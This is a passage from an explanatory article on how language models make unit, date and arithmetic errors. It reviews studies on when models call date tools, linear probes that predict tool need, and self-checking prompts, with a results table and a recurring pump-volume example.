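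Part of the agent's advantage came from reading graphs better, so these figures don't show that it converts more reliably than the registry. But the agent could handle conversions that the pipeline missed. For one paper on decaying dark matter, the pipeline output the right equation but left the values unconverted, while the agent applied the equation. The registry prevents double conversions but limits flexibility, and that limitation matters more as models improve.

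### Whether models call a date tool when they need one

A calendar program helps only if the model calls it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models 15 kinds of single-step task, each with suitable tools. The date tools could add days to a date, count the days between two dates and find the day of the week.

The models tended to call tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced unnecessary calls, but also needed ones. Accuracy on hard tasks fell by an average of 11 percentage points. When asked to reason about whether a tool was necessary, Llama-3.3-70B described calls without making them, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 48%.

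The models' internal states were more informative. Sun and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would fail without a tool. In 89–96% of pairs, the probes ranked a task the model would fail above one it would solve. The researchers then started each of the model's replies with a sentence based on the prediction, such as "I need to use a tool for this question." This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points.

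These results combine dates with arithmetic, code and other tasks, so the figures for dates alone could be better or worse. They also concern solving problems, not checking solutions.

Even a model that knew when to call the tool could still get the day count wrong in the pump problem. One of the benchmark's examples gives 14 days between 25 February and 10 March 2024, which leaves out one of the end dates. A model that used such a tool for the pump problem would have to add the missing day itself.

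### Asking for a check of units and size

A simpler option is to ask the model to check its work without any tools. The prompt in *Think Again or Think Longer?* tells the model to make at least two checks and to repair the answer only if one fails. Checking "units or bounds" is one of four checks it suggests. The others are rebuilding the equations, substituting the answer back and solving the problem another way. The study used Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to write and check the solutions.

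| Test | Correct before checking | Correct after checking | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 59.0% | 75.5% | 2.2% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 93.4% | 93.4% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 76.5% | 72.3% | 5.9% |

The gain on MATH500 came from solutions that had run out of space before reaching an answer. Accuracy on those rose from 12% to 49%, but accuracy on finished solutions fell from 98.2% to 97.8%. Giving the model twice as much space at the start, without any checking, raised overall accuracy to 76.0%.

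GSM8K is closer to the pump problem. Checking every GSM8K answer fixed as many answers as it made wrong, and accuracy on finished solutions fell from 95.7% to 94.6%. Checking only the 3% of answers that looked most recoverable, mainly unfinished ones, raised overall accuracy to 94.5% without making any correct answers wrong.

Since the model could choose its checks, the study doesn't show what a unit check achieves on its own. Some wrong answers in the study also went uncaught because the solution and the check relied on the same misconception.

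### What a program has to be told

A program can return 435, 523, 426 or 422 litres for the pump without an arithmetic mistake, depending on the gallon, the counting rule and whether the user includes the leak. A person or a model has to read the problem to choose among them.

Software can require an explicit choice of unit or counting rule. A unit library could reject "gallon" unless the user specifies US or imperial, and a calendar program could require the user to specify whether to count the first and last days. The dark-matter registry similarly sends unfamiliar quantities to a human. The choice can still be wrong, as when a model gave the tribunal deadline program a starting date one day early.

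Even when a program converts every value correctly, an expert sometimes has to decide which value belongs in a collection. For one dark-matter experiment, Yuan and Ramanathan's agent extracted a limit based on optimised assumptions, while the repository contained a more conservative limit from the same paper.

A missing factor is harder for software to catch, because 115 × 3.785 is a complete calculation whether or not the hose leaks. A program can require the factor only if someone has already written the full formula into it. This is feasible for standard calculations, such as the radiation doses in Nusrat's test, where software could require a value for the inverse-square correction. A one-off problem about a leaking hose has no standard formula, so whoever sets up the calculation has to notice the leak.
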